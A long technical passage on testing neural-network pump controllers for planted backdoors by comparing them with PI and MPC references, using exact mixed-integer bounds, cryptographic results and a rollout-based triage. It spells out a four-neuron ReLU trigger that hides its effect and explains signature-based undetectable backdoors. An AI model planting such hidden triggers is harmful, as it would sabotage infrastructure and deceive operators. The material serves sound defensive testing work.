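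The slope outside the region gives no warning because a neural network can hide a local change completely. A ReLU neuron, the most common kind, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Write (*a*)⁺ for the larger of *a* and 0. Four such neurons can build the backdoor's response to the level:

$$b(h) = 100\left[(h-2.00)^+ - (h-2.01)^+ - (h-2.09)^+ + (h-2.10)^+\right]$$

This is 1 between 2.01 and 2.09 m and 0 below 2.00 m and above 2.10 m. Subtracting it from the ordinary command and limiting the result to the pump's range stops the pump inside the region and leaves the command unchanged outside it. Above 2.10 m all four neurons are active, but their contributions cancel, so the slope there is the same as in a clean network.

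Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a perfect cancellation, and a planted trigger region will often have softer edges than this. If softer edges let an ascent succeed from 20 per cent of the range of each of six inputs, rather than 5 per cent, about one start in 16,000 succeeds instead of one in 64 million. Running about 47,000 starts then takes a few minutes on one processor core and gives a 95 per cent chance of success. Gradient ascent is worth running first whenever the weights are available, but finding nothing doesn't put a limit on the divergence.

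### The largest divergence as an optimisation problem

A function is piecewise affine if its domain splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions and the function is a linear expression plus a constant in each. A ReLU network is piecewise affine because each of its neurons switches between two linear rules. An MPC law for a linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost is also piecewise affine. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) use this property to compute the largest difference between the network and the MPC law exactly. The difference is also piecewise affine, so over a bounded set with flat sides its largest value lies at a corner of some region. The stretch from 2.01 to 2.09 m in the example is one such region, and its small width doesn't make it harder to find.

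Listing all the regions would take too long, because 40 ReLU neurons can be on or off in about a trillion combinations. Fabiani and Goulart instead write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. In such a program, the objective and constraints are linear, but some variables must be 0 or 1.

Each neuron gets one 0–1 variable *s*, which is 1 when the neuron is on. Let *a* be the neuron's input, *v* its output, and $\underline{a}$ and $\bar{a}$ a lower and an upper bound on *a*, the first negative and the second positive. In the form that Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, give, the neuron becomes

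$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge a, \qquad v \le \bar{a}\,s, \qquad v \le a - \underline{a}\,(1-s), \qquad s \in \{0,1\}$$

The constraints exactly reproduce the neuron (*h* − 2.10)⁺ from the backdoor above, whose input lies between −1.1 and 2.9 for levels from 1 to 5 m. At 3 m the input is 0.9. Setting *s* = 1 forces *v* to be 0.9, while *s* = 0 is impossible because it would require *v* to be both at least 0.9 and at most 0. At 1.5 m the input is −0.6, and only *s* = 0 works, with *v* = 0.

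The MPC is harder to include because its command is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. Fabiani and Goulart replace that problem with its optimality conditions. Let *x* be the inputs and *z* the whole planned sequence of commands, shifted by a term linear in *x*. The MPC problem is then

$$\min_{z}\; \tfrac12 z^\top H z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Nz \le d + Sx$$

where the matrices and the vector *d* come from the cost, the plant model and the limits. A plan is optimal exactly when it satisfies these conditions for some *μ*, *r* and *σ*:

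$$\begin{aligned}
& z + H^{-1}N^\top \mu = 0, \qquad Nz + r = d + Sx\\
& 0 \le r \le \bar r\,(1-\sigma), \qquad 0 \le \mu \le \bar\mu\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma_i \in \{0,1\}
\end{aligned}$$

For each limit, *r* is the distance between the plan and the limit, and *μ* measures how strongly the limit moves the plan away from the unconstrained optimum. A limit that the plan doesn't reach cannot affect it, so at least one of *r* and *μ* must be zero. The 0–1 variable *σ* selects which one is forced to zero, and the constants $\bar r$ and $\bar\mu$ are upper bounds on *r* and *μ*. The first command in the plan is $u^R = C(z - H^{-1}D^\top x)$, where *D* also comes from the cost function and *C* selects the first step.

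The complete program for one actuator is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max \quad & u^L - u^R\\
\text{subject to} \quad & x \in X\\
& \text{the neuron constraints for every neuron of the learned controller}\\
& u^L = \text{the weighted sum of the last layer's outputs}\\
& \text{the optimality conditions of the MPC, with } u^R \text{ as its first command}
\end{aligned}$$

The maximum is over *x* and all the other variables together. The tester solves the program again with *u*ᴿ − *u*ᴸ as the objective. The larger of the two results, divided by the actuator's range, is the largest divergence in the set *X*, and the solution includes the state where that divergence occurs. If the software limits the network's output to the actuator's range, two more ReLU neurons represent the limits.

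The reservoir's MPC fits this form once its cost includes a tiny quadratic penalty on the commands. Without the penalty, the cost is linear and several plans can tie for the lowest cost, but Fabiani and Goulart's conditions require a unique optimum. With the penalty, the price can vary as an input, because it appears in the optimality conditions only as an added term.

A PI reference is much simpler. With its accumulated part at the steady-state value, the PI command is

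$$u^R = (y)^+ - (y-1)^+, \qquad y = 0.4\,(3.5-h) + 10q$$

which takes two 0–1 variables. An MPC with 96 steps and four limits per step (two on the level and two on the pump) takes 384. The operator rule jumps at its thresholds, but a few 0–1 variables can represent that as well. Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, extend the exact method to other traditional controllers for linear plants whose dynamics are uncertain, after proving that these controllers are piecewise affine too.

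Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh are not piecewise affine. The tester can enclose each smooth curve between straight lines, which gives a valid upper bound on the divergence but not the exact maximum.

### How large a network the solver can handle

The solver first lets every 0–1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but overestimates the maximum. It then fixes variables one at a time, creating branches, and solves the smaller problem in each. If a branch's upper bound is below the largest divergence already found, the solver discards the branch. Starting with a large divergence from gradient ascent therefore helps it discard branches sooner.

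Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on rows of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers. These systems had four to eight state variables and up to three actuators, with each command limited to ±1. For each of six configurations, they trained a ReLU network on 20,000 commands from an MPC that planned five steps ahead, then used a laptop to compute the network's largest error.

| Neurons | Largest error | Error that stability tolerates | Solution time |
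|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 s |
| 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 s |
| 73 | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1,179 s |
| 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 s |
| 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 s |
| 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 s |

The command range is 2, so these errors are divergences of 0.1 to 14 per cent of that range. If a network's largest error is below the value in the third column, the network is certain to bring the plant close to its target and keep it there. All six networks met this condition. For five of them, the proof also rules out any backdoor that shifts a command by more than 1.6 per cent of its range anywhere in the set.

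The 73-neuron network shows why looking for the largest divergence is better than testing performance. Over 1,000 simulated starts, its average cost differed from the MPC's by about 0.001 per cent, yet in at least one state its command was off by 14 per cent of the range.

Solution time depended heavily on the number of actuators. Adding a second actuator to the plant with two masses raised it from 13 to 225 seconds, while adding a fourth mass to a plant with three, without changing the number of actuators, raised it only from 825 to 1,083 seconds. For comparison, listing all the regions of the MPC law took 122 seconds for the smallest problem, which had 2,235 regions, and 810 seconds for the next smallest, which had 9,161. Fabiani and Goulart stopped the listing after an hour for the other four problems.

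The same method can compute the largest difference in local gain between the two controllers.

Sosnin and Tsay studied how tighter bounds on each neuron's input can speed up the calculation. At *h* = 1.5 m, the neuron (*h* − 2.10)⁺ outputs 0. But while *s* may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow an output of up to 0.36 with bounds of −1.1 and 2.9, and up to 4.7 with loose bounds of −10 and 10. Loose bounds make the solver's early estimates too high, so it discards fewer branches. Tight bounds can also show that a neuron is always on or always off, which removes its 0–1 variable.

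Their plant had four state variables and two actuators, and the MPC had a nine-step horizon. They trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60, and gave the solver an hour for each network. Propagating the range of the inputs through the network layer by layer gives the quickest bounds on the neurons' values, and solving a separate mixed-integer program for every neuron gives the tightest.

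| | Six layers of 10 | One layer of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks solved, quickest bounds | 67 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
| Networks solved, tightest bounds | 73 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Average solution time, quickest bounds | 1,238 s | 2,173 s |
| Average solution time, tightest bounds | 885 s | 1,820 s |

The average times cover only the networks that the solver could handle with every kind of bound Sosnin and Tsay tried. The tightest bounds took less than six seconds per network to compute, so they were always worth computing, but the improvement was modest. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that most of the difficulty comes from the MPC's part of the program, which tighter bounds on the neurons don't affect. This is a strong argument for starting with a PI reference, especially since the MPC for the Brussels house planned 96 steps ahead, more than ten times as far as theirs.

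A solver stopped before it finishes still bounds the largest divergence. If after an hour it has found a state with a divergence of 0.62 and proved an upper bound of 0.80, the largest divergence in the set is between those two values. A tester who only needs to know whether any state exceeds the threshold can stop the solver as soon as the upper bound falls below it. Splitting the set into smaller ranges of level and price tightens the bounds on the neurons and lets separate computers work on the parts.

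### Policies that should differ from the reference

All of these networks were copies of an MPC, so any large error was a fault. But a policy trained to outperform its reference will usually have a large maximum divergence for good reasons. For example, when the reservoir is at 2.0 m and cheap power is less than an hour away, stopping the pump is sound but gives a divergence of 1, the largest possible. The solver can correctly return this state as the maximum and stop immediately, and the tester will have learned nothing about a backdoor.

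The obvious remedy is to exclude the explained state and solve again. To exclude a box of states, the tester adds constraints that force the solution outside at least one of its sides. Suppose stopping the pump is justified for levels between 1.9 and 2.4 m with less than an hour of peak price left, and write *τ* for the hours left. Three more 0–1 variables exclude this box:

$$h \le 1.9 + 3.1(1-t_1), \quad h \ge 2.4 - 1.4(1-t_2), \quad \tau \ge t_3, \quad t_1+t_2+t_3 \ge 1$$

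Both controllers' commands change continuously with the inputs, so the next maximum will probably lie right beside the box and have the same innocent cause. The tester could add hundreds of boxes without finding a divergence with a different cause.

It is better to exclude states with one argument that covers them all. With demand at 0.05 m³ per second, stopping the pump for the rest of the peak lowers the level by 0.45*τ*. Stopping is safe whenever *h* ≥ 1 + 0.45*τ*, so this linear inequality excludes every state where postponing all pumping is both safe and cheaper. In the remaining peak-price states, the controller has to pump at some point before the price drops, so a stopped pump needs a better explanation.

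The argument justifies only less pumping than the PI controller calls for. The tester should still search the excluded states for cases where the learned controller pumps more, since saving money can't explain extra pumping at peak price. The excluded states are also still a good place to hide a backdoor. For example, the backdoor that switches the pump on and off every 15 minutes could issue only commands that look reasonable individually.

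The tester can also keep all the states and change the objective. If the learned controller typically runs the pump at 30 per cent of the PI command at peak price, the tester can maximise the distance between *u*ᴸ and 0.3*u*ᴿ. The difference is still linear in both commands, so the program is no harder. The tester can then compute the same maximum for several clean policies. If their maxima are all below 0.3 in some regime and the suspect policy's is 0.9, the state the solver returns is a strong candidate, even though nobody has explained the smaller differences.

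### Bounds on trajectories and costs

A bound on the commands limits the plant's behaviour only indirectly. In the reservoir, a divergence of *D* changes the level by at most 0.9*D* metres per hour, so a proven maximum of 0.01 allows at most 0.9 cm of extra drift per hour. If the learned controller always stays within 0.01 of the PI command for the same state, and that command is within the pump's limits, feedback keeps the total gap in level to at most 2.5 cm.

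Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, calculate such a limit for plants with uncertain dynamics. They compare two closed loops that start from the same state, one under the neural controller and one under a trusted reference controller. With *y* and *ŷ* as the outputs of the two plants, they look for the smallest *γ* that they can prove for

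$$\frac{\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\lVert y\rVert_2^2+\lVert \hat y\rVert_2^2}} \le \gamma$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the squared signal added up over time. A second bound covers the largest gap at any one moment. If *γ* is 0.05, their result limits the accumulated gap to 10.5 per cent of the reference output.

The proof splits the difference between the two commands into two parts:

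$$\pi(y)-\pi^*(\hat y) = \big[\pi(y)-\pi(\hat y)\big] + \big[\pi(\hat y)-\pi^*(\hat y)\big]$$

Here π is the neural controller and π* is the reference. The first part is the network's reaction to the gap between the outputs, and the range of the network's local gains limits this reaction. The second part is the divergence between the two controllers for the same input. Zenati and colleagues assume this part is small and bounded because training minimises it. They tried the method on a robot arm and a simulated Apollo lander.

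That assumption is the weak point in a backdoor test. A policy trained to save money has a large second part, so the resulting bound may be useless. For a policy trained to imitate, the second part is small on the training data but could be as large as the actuator's range in a trigger region. Estimating it from samples would leave out the states in that region. The tester should take the limit from the mixed-integer program, which covers every state in the set.

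A bound on cost avoids penalising a policy for being better than its reference. Bellis, Denil and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for the Competitive Analysis of Model Predictive Controllers*, define the regret of a controller *u* as the largest amount by which its cost can exceed that of an alternative *c* from some class *C*, at any time *t*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(u) = \sup_{c \in C}\, \sup_{t}\, \big(J_t(u) - J_t(c)\big)$$

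Differences that save money don't add to the learned controller's regret against the PI controller, but wasteful pumping at peak price does. The cost used to compute regret must include everything the operator cares about, because regret based on the bill alone would miss a backdoor that stops the pump at peak.

Bellis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every system whether the regret stays below a given limit. In their approximate method, they train a network to copy the MPC under study, then use a program that encloses all possible trajectories to check whether the cost difference can reach the limit. If the program reports a violation that the MPC would not produce, they add those states to the training data and repeat. If the suspect controller is already a network, a tester could skip the copying.

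The method is not ready for use in a plant. Bellis and colleagues tested it on a pendulum on a cart and on a self-driving bicycle. They reduced the alternatives to a few fixed command values, but could not certify either controller. Twenty rounds of retraining took more than 90 minutes. The method did reveal that the pendulum's MPC had a different objective from the one its developers intended.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

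The exact method can take impractically long on some networks, and an attacker can build a network on which it almost certainly will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. This holds even if the tester has both versions and can query them freely.

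The construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker builds this check into the network, which treats part of every input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several readings, as a possible signature. The network gives its normal output unless the signature is valid, in which case the backdoor controls the output. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature.

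Reading the weights doesn't help find such an input either, though it might expose the checking circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. They also construct backdoors that a tester with all the weights can't detect, but only for two particular ways of training simple networks, and under stronger assumptions about specific mathematical problems.

The main theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on this assumption. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, so the theorem does not contradict the exact method, whose running time can grow exponentially. On such a network, the solver would probably reach its time limit with its upper bound still high.

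The proof is for classifiers, but Goldwasser and colleagues also define a version for networks with continuous outputs, in which the attacker pushes the output close to either end of its range. A pump command would fit that definition.

The inputs must also have enough bits to hold a signature, and common schemes need several hundred. If the reservoir's controller has four inputs with 12 bits each, a tester could try all 2⁴⁸ possible inputs in about 200 years on one processor core, or a week on 10,000. A controller that takes 27 inputs as 64-bit numbers has 1,728 bits, which is more than enough. Rounding every reading to the sensor's real resolution before it reaches the network removes most of those bits, with almost no downside. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a related defence, which averages the network's output over small random changes to the input. It fails if the attacker can make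 larger changes than the random ones.

The theorem also limits comparisons with a PI controller or an MPC. Anyone who has the clean network can also run the PI formula, so if comparing the suspect network with that formula led efficiently to a triggered input, it would be an efficient way to find an input on which the clean and backdoored networks differ. The theorem rules out any such method. Because these references are only approximate, the comparison also produces innocent divergences. But the plant will practically never produce a valid signature by itself, so this kind of backdoor is dangerous only if the attacker can alter the inputs during operation.

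The attacker must also be able to get the signature check into the network. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't do this. Training has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a rule that is infeasible to learn never gets into the network. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can relearn a rule that training did learn. In tests on four language models, the attack and the recovery both worked when the secret key was simple, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule infeasible to learn.

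The first half of this argument probably also applies when an operator uses their own training code with a malicious simulator, because the policy must still learn its trigger from experience. Kaneko did not study simulators or controllers. If the operator also uses the supplier's training software or starting weights, the attacker has other ways to insert a backdoor. The second half helps a plant operator less, because the operator has no examples of the trigger to learn from.

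## Separating explained from unexplained divergences

Sampling, guided search and exact optimisation all give the tester a list of states where the two controllers differ widely. If the supplier trained the learned controller to beat the PI formula, most of these differences will not come from a backdoor. The tester has to dismiss those without also dismissing any that do.

### The objection from intended difference

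An operator buys a learned controller because it behaves differently from the PI formula. A test that flags differences will therefore flag the behaviour the operator wanted, most often where that behaviour is most valuable. In *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, Kley-Holsteg (2026) used records from a German water supplier to schedule the pumps of a storage tank much like the reservoir. The best schedule cost up to 9 per cent less than one that ignored electricity prices, entirely because it pumped at different times, but it carried somewhat more operational risk.

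Operators already find such differences hard to accept. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) studied a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory. They warn that even a good learned controller may run the plant in patterns far from the familiar rules. Those rules are not a definitive standard either. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a competition in controlling simulated buildings, supplies four hand-written controllers that a practitioner might plausibly use, and none is best in all conditions. A PID controller with extra hot-water control performs best of the four in most weather, except when it is hot and humid, when a fixed setpoint does better.

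A legitimate difference between the learned and classical controllers should have a benefit that an independent model of the plant reproduces. For example, if the learned controller stops a pump to save money, a simulation built from the plant drawings and the tariff should show a lower bill.

An operator with a model good enough to judge every command might be able to run an MPC on it and skip the learned controller. In the Brussels house, the MPC used about as little energy as the networks did. But finding the best command is much harder than judging one. The MPC has to search through whole sequences of commands and finish before the next command is due, while the tester needs only two simulated runs for each state and can take all night over them.

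The tester may be unable to explain an innocent divergence if its benefit comes from something the tester's model leaves out. Suppose the real pump is most efficient at 60 per cent speed and the learned controller makes use of this, but the model assumes the same efficiency at every speed. The model will then show no benefit, and the divergence will remain unexplained. An unexplained divergence is therefore only a reason to look further.

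### The triage procedure

1. Sort the flagged states into groups that share an operating regime, the sign of the difference and what happens next.
2. From the most extreme states in each group, run an independent model of the plant forward under both commands.
3. Compare the costs and the distance to every limit.
4. Name a reason for the difference, and check that the benefit disappears when the model no longer contains that reason.
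5. Check that the same reason also accounts for the learned controller's commands at neighbouring states.

A group counts as explained only if it passes steps 3 to 5.

Grouping saves work, but a group can hide a triggered state, as the clusters of Pranger and colleagues can. If a group holds 50 states where the controller waits for cheap power and one where a backdoor stops the pump, a typical member will have a good explanation. The tester should therefore start with the states that have the largest unexplained remainders and those closest to a limit.

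Comparing consequences is an established way of explaining what a learned agent does. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) simulates the agent's policy and an alternative from the same state, and lists the consequences that only one of them has. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, apply the idea to pairs of agents in a video game and on a simulated highway. One agent leads, and whenever the second would act differently, it follows its own policy for a few steps and then returns to the leader's path. Amitai and Amir rank each disagreement by how much the values of the two end states differ, since many disagreements barely affect the outcome, such as overtaking a car on the left instead of the right. They then swap the roles, because the leader determines which states come up. For the reservoir, this means starting rollouts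 from states on the learned controller's path as well as on the PI controller's.

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came closer to what a backdoor test needs. They separated disagreements where one agent is better from those where both can do the task but prefer different strategies. In their driving simulation, for example, a cautious agent merges behind another car, while a fast one merges in front. They count a disagreement as a matter of preference if both agents are confident in their choices and place about equal value on the starting state and on where they end up.

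This rule relies on the agents' own value estimates, which are no more trustworthy here than when they are used to rank whole trajectories. An agent poisoned in the simulator of Rathbun and colleagues may rate a harmful outcome highly, and the rule could then classify the backdoor as a preference. The tester should replace both agents' estimates with costs from a model that did not come from the supplier.

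The tester also has to decide how long each command lasts and which controller acts afterwards. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) hold an alternative command for a chosen interval in a simulated system of four water tanks, then return control to the original policy. In a backdoor test, a short interval can hide the harm. Suppose a backdoor stops the pump for two hours when the level is 1.8 m and demand is 0.05 m³ per second. If the tester holds the stop for 15 minutes and then lets the PI controller take over, the level falls by 11 cm and recovers. If the learned controller keeps control, the level drops to 0.9 m, below the limit. The tester should run both versions, the first to measure the effect of a single command and the second to see what the learned controller does next.

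### States A and B

State A has a level of 3.0 m and a demand of 0.05 m³ per second. State B has a level of 4.7 m and a demand of 0.02 m³ per second. Suppose that three hours of peak price remain in both states and the model holds each command for all three hours.

| After three hours | A, learned (0.2) | A, PI (0.7) | B, learned (0.5) | B, PI (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 60 kWh | 210 kWh | 150 kWh | 0 |
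| Bill at peak price | 14.4 | 50.4 | 36.0 | 0 |
| Level | 2.19 m | 3.54 m | 5 m, overflowing | 4.16 m |
| Off-peak cost of making up the lower level | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total cost | 26.4 | 50.4 | 36.0 | 7.5 |
| Time to the nearest limit if the command continues | 7.4 hours, minimum | 11.1 hours, full | 67 minutes, full | 20.6 hours, minimum |

At A the learned controller puts off 50 kWh of pumping each hour. The operator buys that energy later at 0.08 per kWh instead of 0.24, which saves 8.0 per hour, or 24.0 over the three hours. The level falls by 0.27 m an hour and would reach the minimum only after 7.4 hours, long after cheap power starts. If the PI controller runs freely instead of holding 0.7, it slows the pump as the tank fills, and the saving shrinks to about 20.

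At B, the learned controller buys 50 kWh an hour at 0.24 to store water it could have pumped later at 0.08, so it loses 8.0 an hour. After 67 minutes the tank is full, and 108 m³ an hour runs to waste. Over three hours, its command costs 28.5 more than the PI controller's. The other divergence was just as large, but it saves money and stays within the limits, while the one at B loses money and breaks a limit.

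These conclusions depend on how accurate the model is. Lademann and colleagues describe a simulator that engineers calibrated with measurements from the heating network. Over two days, it still had errors of 6 per cent for electrical energy and 5 per cent for gas, and the controller trained in it performed clearly worse in the factory than in simulation. For the reservoir, a 6 per cent error in the pump's power at all speeds would only move the saving at A to between 22.6 and 25.4. An error at one speed matters more, because it affects one rollout and not the other. Even so, the pump would have to draw 53 kW instead of 20 kW at a command of 0.2 to cancel the saving. If a calculated benefit is smaller than the model's likely error, the group should stay unexplained.

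Checking the margin requires more than one demand forecast. If demand at A is 0.08 instead of 0.05 for the whole peak and the command stays at 0.2, the level ends at 1.38 m, still above the minimum. Kley-Holsteg uses a stricter lower bound, enough water to cover an hour of unusually high demand if the pumps fail. At a demand of 0.08 that bound is 1.72 m, which is 0.72 m above the minimum, so holding the command at 0.2 would violate it. But a working controller should pump more as the level falls, and the tester can check this by letting the controller run freely. The schedules of Ürkmez and colleagues adjust similarly, since each includes rules for changing later pumping in response to earlier forecast errors.

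### Testing the stated reason

A lower cost in the model shows that the command was good, but the controller may have issued it for some other reason. To check the supposed reason, the tester can remove it from the model and repeat the rollouts.

| Reason | Example in the reservoir | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | waiting for cheap power | use the same price at all hours |
| Forecast | filling the tank before a surge in demand | keep demand at its present value |
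| Delay | starting early because the water takes time to arrive | let the water arrive at once |
| Constraint | pumping hard near the 1 m minimum | lower the minimum |

At A, a flat price of 0.24 removes all the benefit, because a deferred kilowatt-hour then costs the same later as it does now. The price is therefore enough to justify the command. The tester should next give the learned controller the off-peak price at the same level and demand. If it still commands 0.2, it is not responding to the price, even though the price would justify the command.

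At B, three of the four reasons fail immediately. The price is a reason not to pump, the level is far from the minimum, and a delay can't justify overfilling the tank. Only a forecast could justify the command. If demand were about to rise to 0.12 m³ per second, more than the pump can deliver, it would make sense to fill the tank first. The tester can check the forecast the operator stored for that hour. If it shows no surge, B remains unexplained.

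The tester should fix the list of reasons that can explain a divergence before looking at the flagged states. Suppose each reason has a 5 per cent chance of fitting a triggered state by accident. With ten independent reasons, the chance that at least one fits is about 40 per cent.

Kim and colleagues offer two tools for explaining an agent's actions. One splits the agent's expected future reward by objective and by time, which shows an engineer which goal an action serves and when the reward should arrive. The other estimates how much each input contributed to a command. In the four tanks, the error in one lower tank influenced the first pump most, and the error in the other lower tank influenced the second pump most. For the reservoir, a command that depends mainly on the hour and hardly at all on the price would contradict an explanation based on price. Their system also uses language models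 to write the explanation in plain words. The best model picked the right kind of analysis for 97.5 per cent of test questions, but Kim and colleagues judged the explanations only by inspection. An engineer should not clear a group on the basis of a fluent explanation unless the rollouts support it.

Checking neighbouring states catches backdoors that happen to trigger when their action is sensible. Suppose a backdoor stops the pump between 2.0 and 2.1 m on weekday evenings, the level is 2.05 m, and one hour of peak price remains. The PI controller commands full pumping. Stopping the pump saves 16 and the level only falls to 1.6 m, so the rollout makes stopping look like a good decision. But stopping looks just as good at 1.95 and 2.15 m. If the learned controller commands 0.8 at both of those levels and 0 between them, the price does not explain the drop. This check needs only a few points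 on either side, because mapping the region's edges is only worthwhile for groups that remain unexplained.

Clean policies can have dips of this kind too, so the tester should run them at the same points. If several dip in the same place, the task or the training method is probably the cause.

### Controllers without a backdoor are also beaten in many states

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that things other than backdoors can make a controller do worse than a reference, which makes triage much harder. Its tool, Delta, looks for states where an agent earns less reward than it could. Delta first spends two hours searching for starting states that make the agent fail outright, and records every run. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these recordings. Finally, it runs both agents from the same starting states for another two hours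 and flags every start from which the challenger earns more. This second search favours starts that are new, that make the agents behave differently, or from which the challenger has a large lead.

He and colleagues tried this on five standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), and making a one-legged and a two-legged robot move forward (Hopper and Walker2D). They trained the agents themselves with a well-known software library, and nobody had planted a backdoor.

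| Task | Agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Starts that Delta flagged | Outright failures in the first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 105.6 | 77.4 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752.0 | 167.2 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450.0 | 1,183.6 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,738.8 | 154.4 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543.2 | 251.8 |

The counts are averages over five runs. Delta flagged an average of 2,518 starts per task, 50.2 per cent more than the best of three existing search methods found with the same challenger. The Acrobot result is the most informative for a backdoor test because the challenger won from thousands of starts even though it was slightly worse than the agent on average.

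So a controller that performs worse than the reference, or breaks a limit, does not necessarily have a backdoor. These agents succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of ordinary runs, but two hours of searching found between 77 and 1,184 outright failures. The overflow at B could be an ordinary defect of this kind.

The counts overstate the problem somewhat. The search looks for bad cases, so its counts are weak evidence of how common such states are. Delta also flagged any lead, however small. When He and colleagues added random wind to the Hopper task, they ran both agents five times from each start and required a statistically significant lead. The number of flagged starts fell from 1,739 to 88, though part of the drop must come from the repeated runs, which left time to test fewer starts. A tester with an uncertain demand forecast should also repeat each rollout, using the same demand scenarios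 for both commands, and ignore leads too small to matter.

The challenger would make a poor reference for finding a backdoor. The training method that worked best keeps the challenger close to actions in the recordings, which come from the suspect policy. If that policy always stops the pump in the trigger region, the recordings contain no alternative there, and the challenger will probably stop it too. Delta, which He and colleagues designed to find ordinary weaknesses, is useful for that purpose. Retraining the agents on the challengers' better runs cut outright failures on the known bad starts by 74 to 100 per cent.

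### How many unexplained groups are real

Suppose the tester sorts the flagged states of the reservoir into 400 groups, and exactly one of them is a real trigger region. The triage leaves 5 per cent of the innocent groups unexplained because the model is imperfect or the network has ordinary defects. It leaves the real region unexplained 90 per cent of the time and wrongly explains it away in the remaining 10 per cent. These rates are made up for illustration. The expected share of real regions among the unexplained groups is then about

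$$\frac{0.90 \times 1}{0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 399} = \frac{0.90}{20.85} \approx 0.043$$

or one in 23. An engineer who shuts down the plant over the first unexplained group will almost certainly be wrong. But the triage has still reduced 400 groups to about 21, which an engineer can examine one by one.

The figure also assumes that the controller has a backdoor. If only one in 100 controllers from this kind of supplier has one, about one in 2,200 unexplained groups is caused by a backdoor. The number of unexplained groups does little to show whether a controller has a backdoor, because a clean controller would leave 20.0 on average and a backdoored one 20.85.

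Explaining more of the innocent groups improves the odds far more than detecting the real region more reliably. If detection rises from 90 to 100 per cent, the odds improve only from one in 23 to one in 21. If the share of innocent groups left unexplained falls from 5 to 1 per cent, they improve to about one in five. A better pump model can lower that share somewhat, and so can a comparison with clean policies if it explains groups that the rollouts could not.

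The share of unexplained groups that are real also depends on the number of groups. With 40 groups and the same rates, nearly one unexplained group in three would be real. However, the 5 per cent would not stay the same, because larger groups are less likely to have one explanation that fits every member. The number of groups depends on how similar the tester requires their members to be. He and colleagues used three levels of similarity to cluster the runs that Delta had flagged. They found 1,030, 94 or 57 patterns of behaviour for Hopper and 1,506, 1,111 or 445 for Walker2D, but only three or four at any level for MountainCar. The tester should choose the grouping before running the rollouts and report the number of groups with the result.

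### Harms that the cost leaves out

The rollouts at A and B measured energy use and checked the level, but a backdoor can cause damage that affects neither. The backdoor that switches the pump on and off every 15 minutes adds wear through frequent starts. At a steady price, it uses as much energy as a PI controller that holds the pump at 0.5, so the cost comparison shows no difference.

Lademann and colleagues note that wear and security of supply have no direct price. The manufacturer of the gas-fired generators in their heating network specifies an average running time of at least three hours, so the engineers blocked any command that would switch a generator off sooner. They also added penalties to the reward for switching generators on and for wrong temperatures, and used the existing rule-based controller to choose realistic weights.

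A tester can avoid choosing weights by recording each quantity separately. For the reservoir, these could be the bill, the number of pump starts, the total movement of the pump command, the lowest level, the water lost to overflow and the longest time water stays in the tank. A saving on the bill should not offset a much worse result on any other quantity. He et al. similarly note that their comparison is valid only for the reward it uses, and that a tester can add a new concern to the reward and run the test again. This works only for harms somebody has thought of. For example, a model that tracks only volume can't show a pressure surge in the pipes, so the tester should ask the plant's maintenance staff what damages the equipment before choosing the quantities.

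### Benefits that come after the rollout ends

A rollout that is too short makes good commands look bad. Suppose the water level is 3.5 m in the last off-peak hour. The learned controller commands full pumping and the PI controller commands 0.5, so the learned controller buys an extra 50 kWh for 4. A one-hour rollout shows a loss of 4, or no difference if it credits the stored water at the off-peak price. A 24-hour rollout includes the following peak, when the learned controller can save 12 by buying 50 kWh less, so it shows a net gain of 8.

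Some commands move the plant in the wrong direction at first. In the four-tank system of Kim and colleagues, each pump feeds more than one tank, and the learned controller sometimes let a level move away from its new target before bringing it back. When they made the controller do the opposite, that level improved immediately, but the wrong-way movement in another tank grew worse, and so did overall control. A tester who judged the original command by its first minute would have flagged it.

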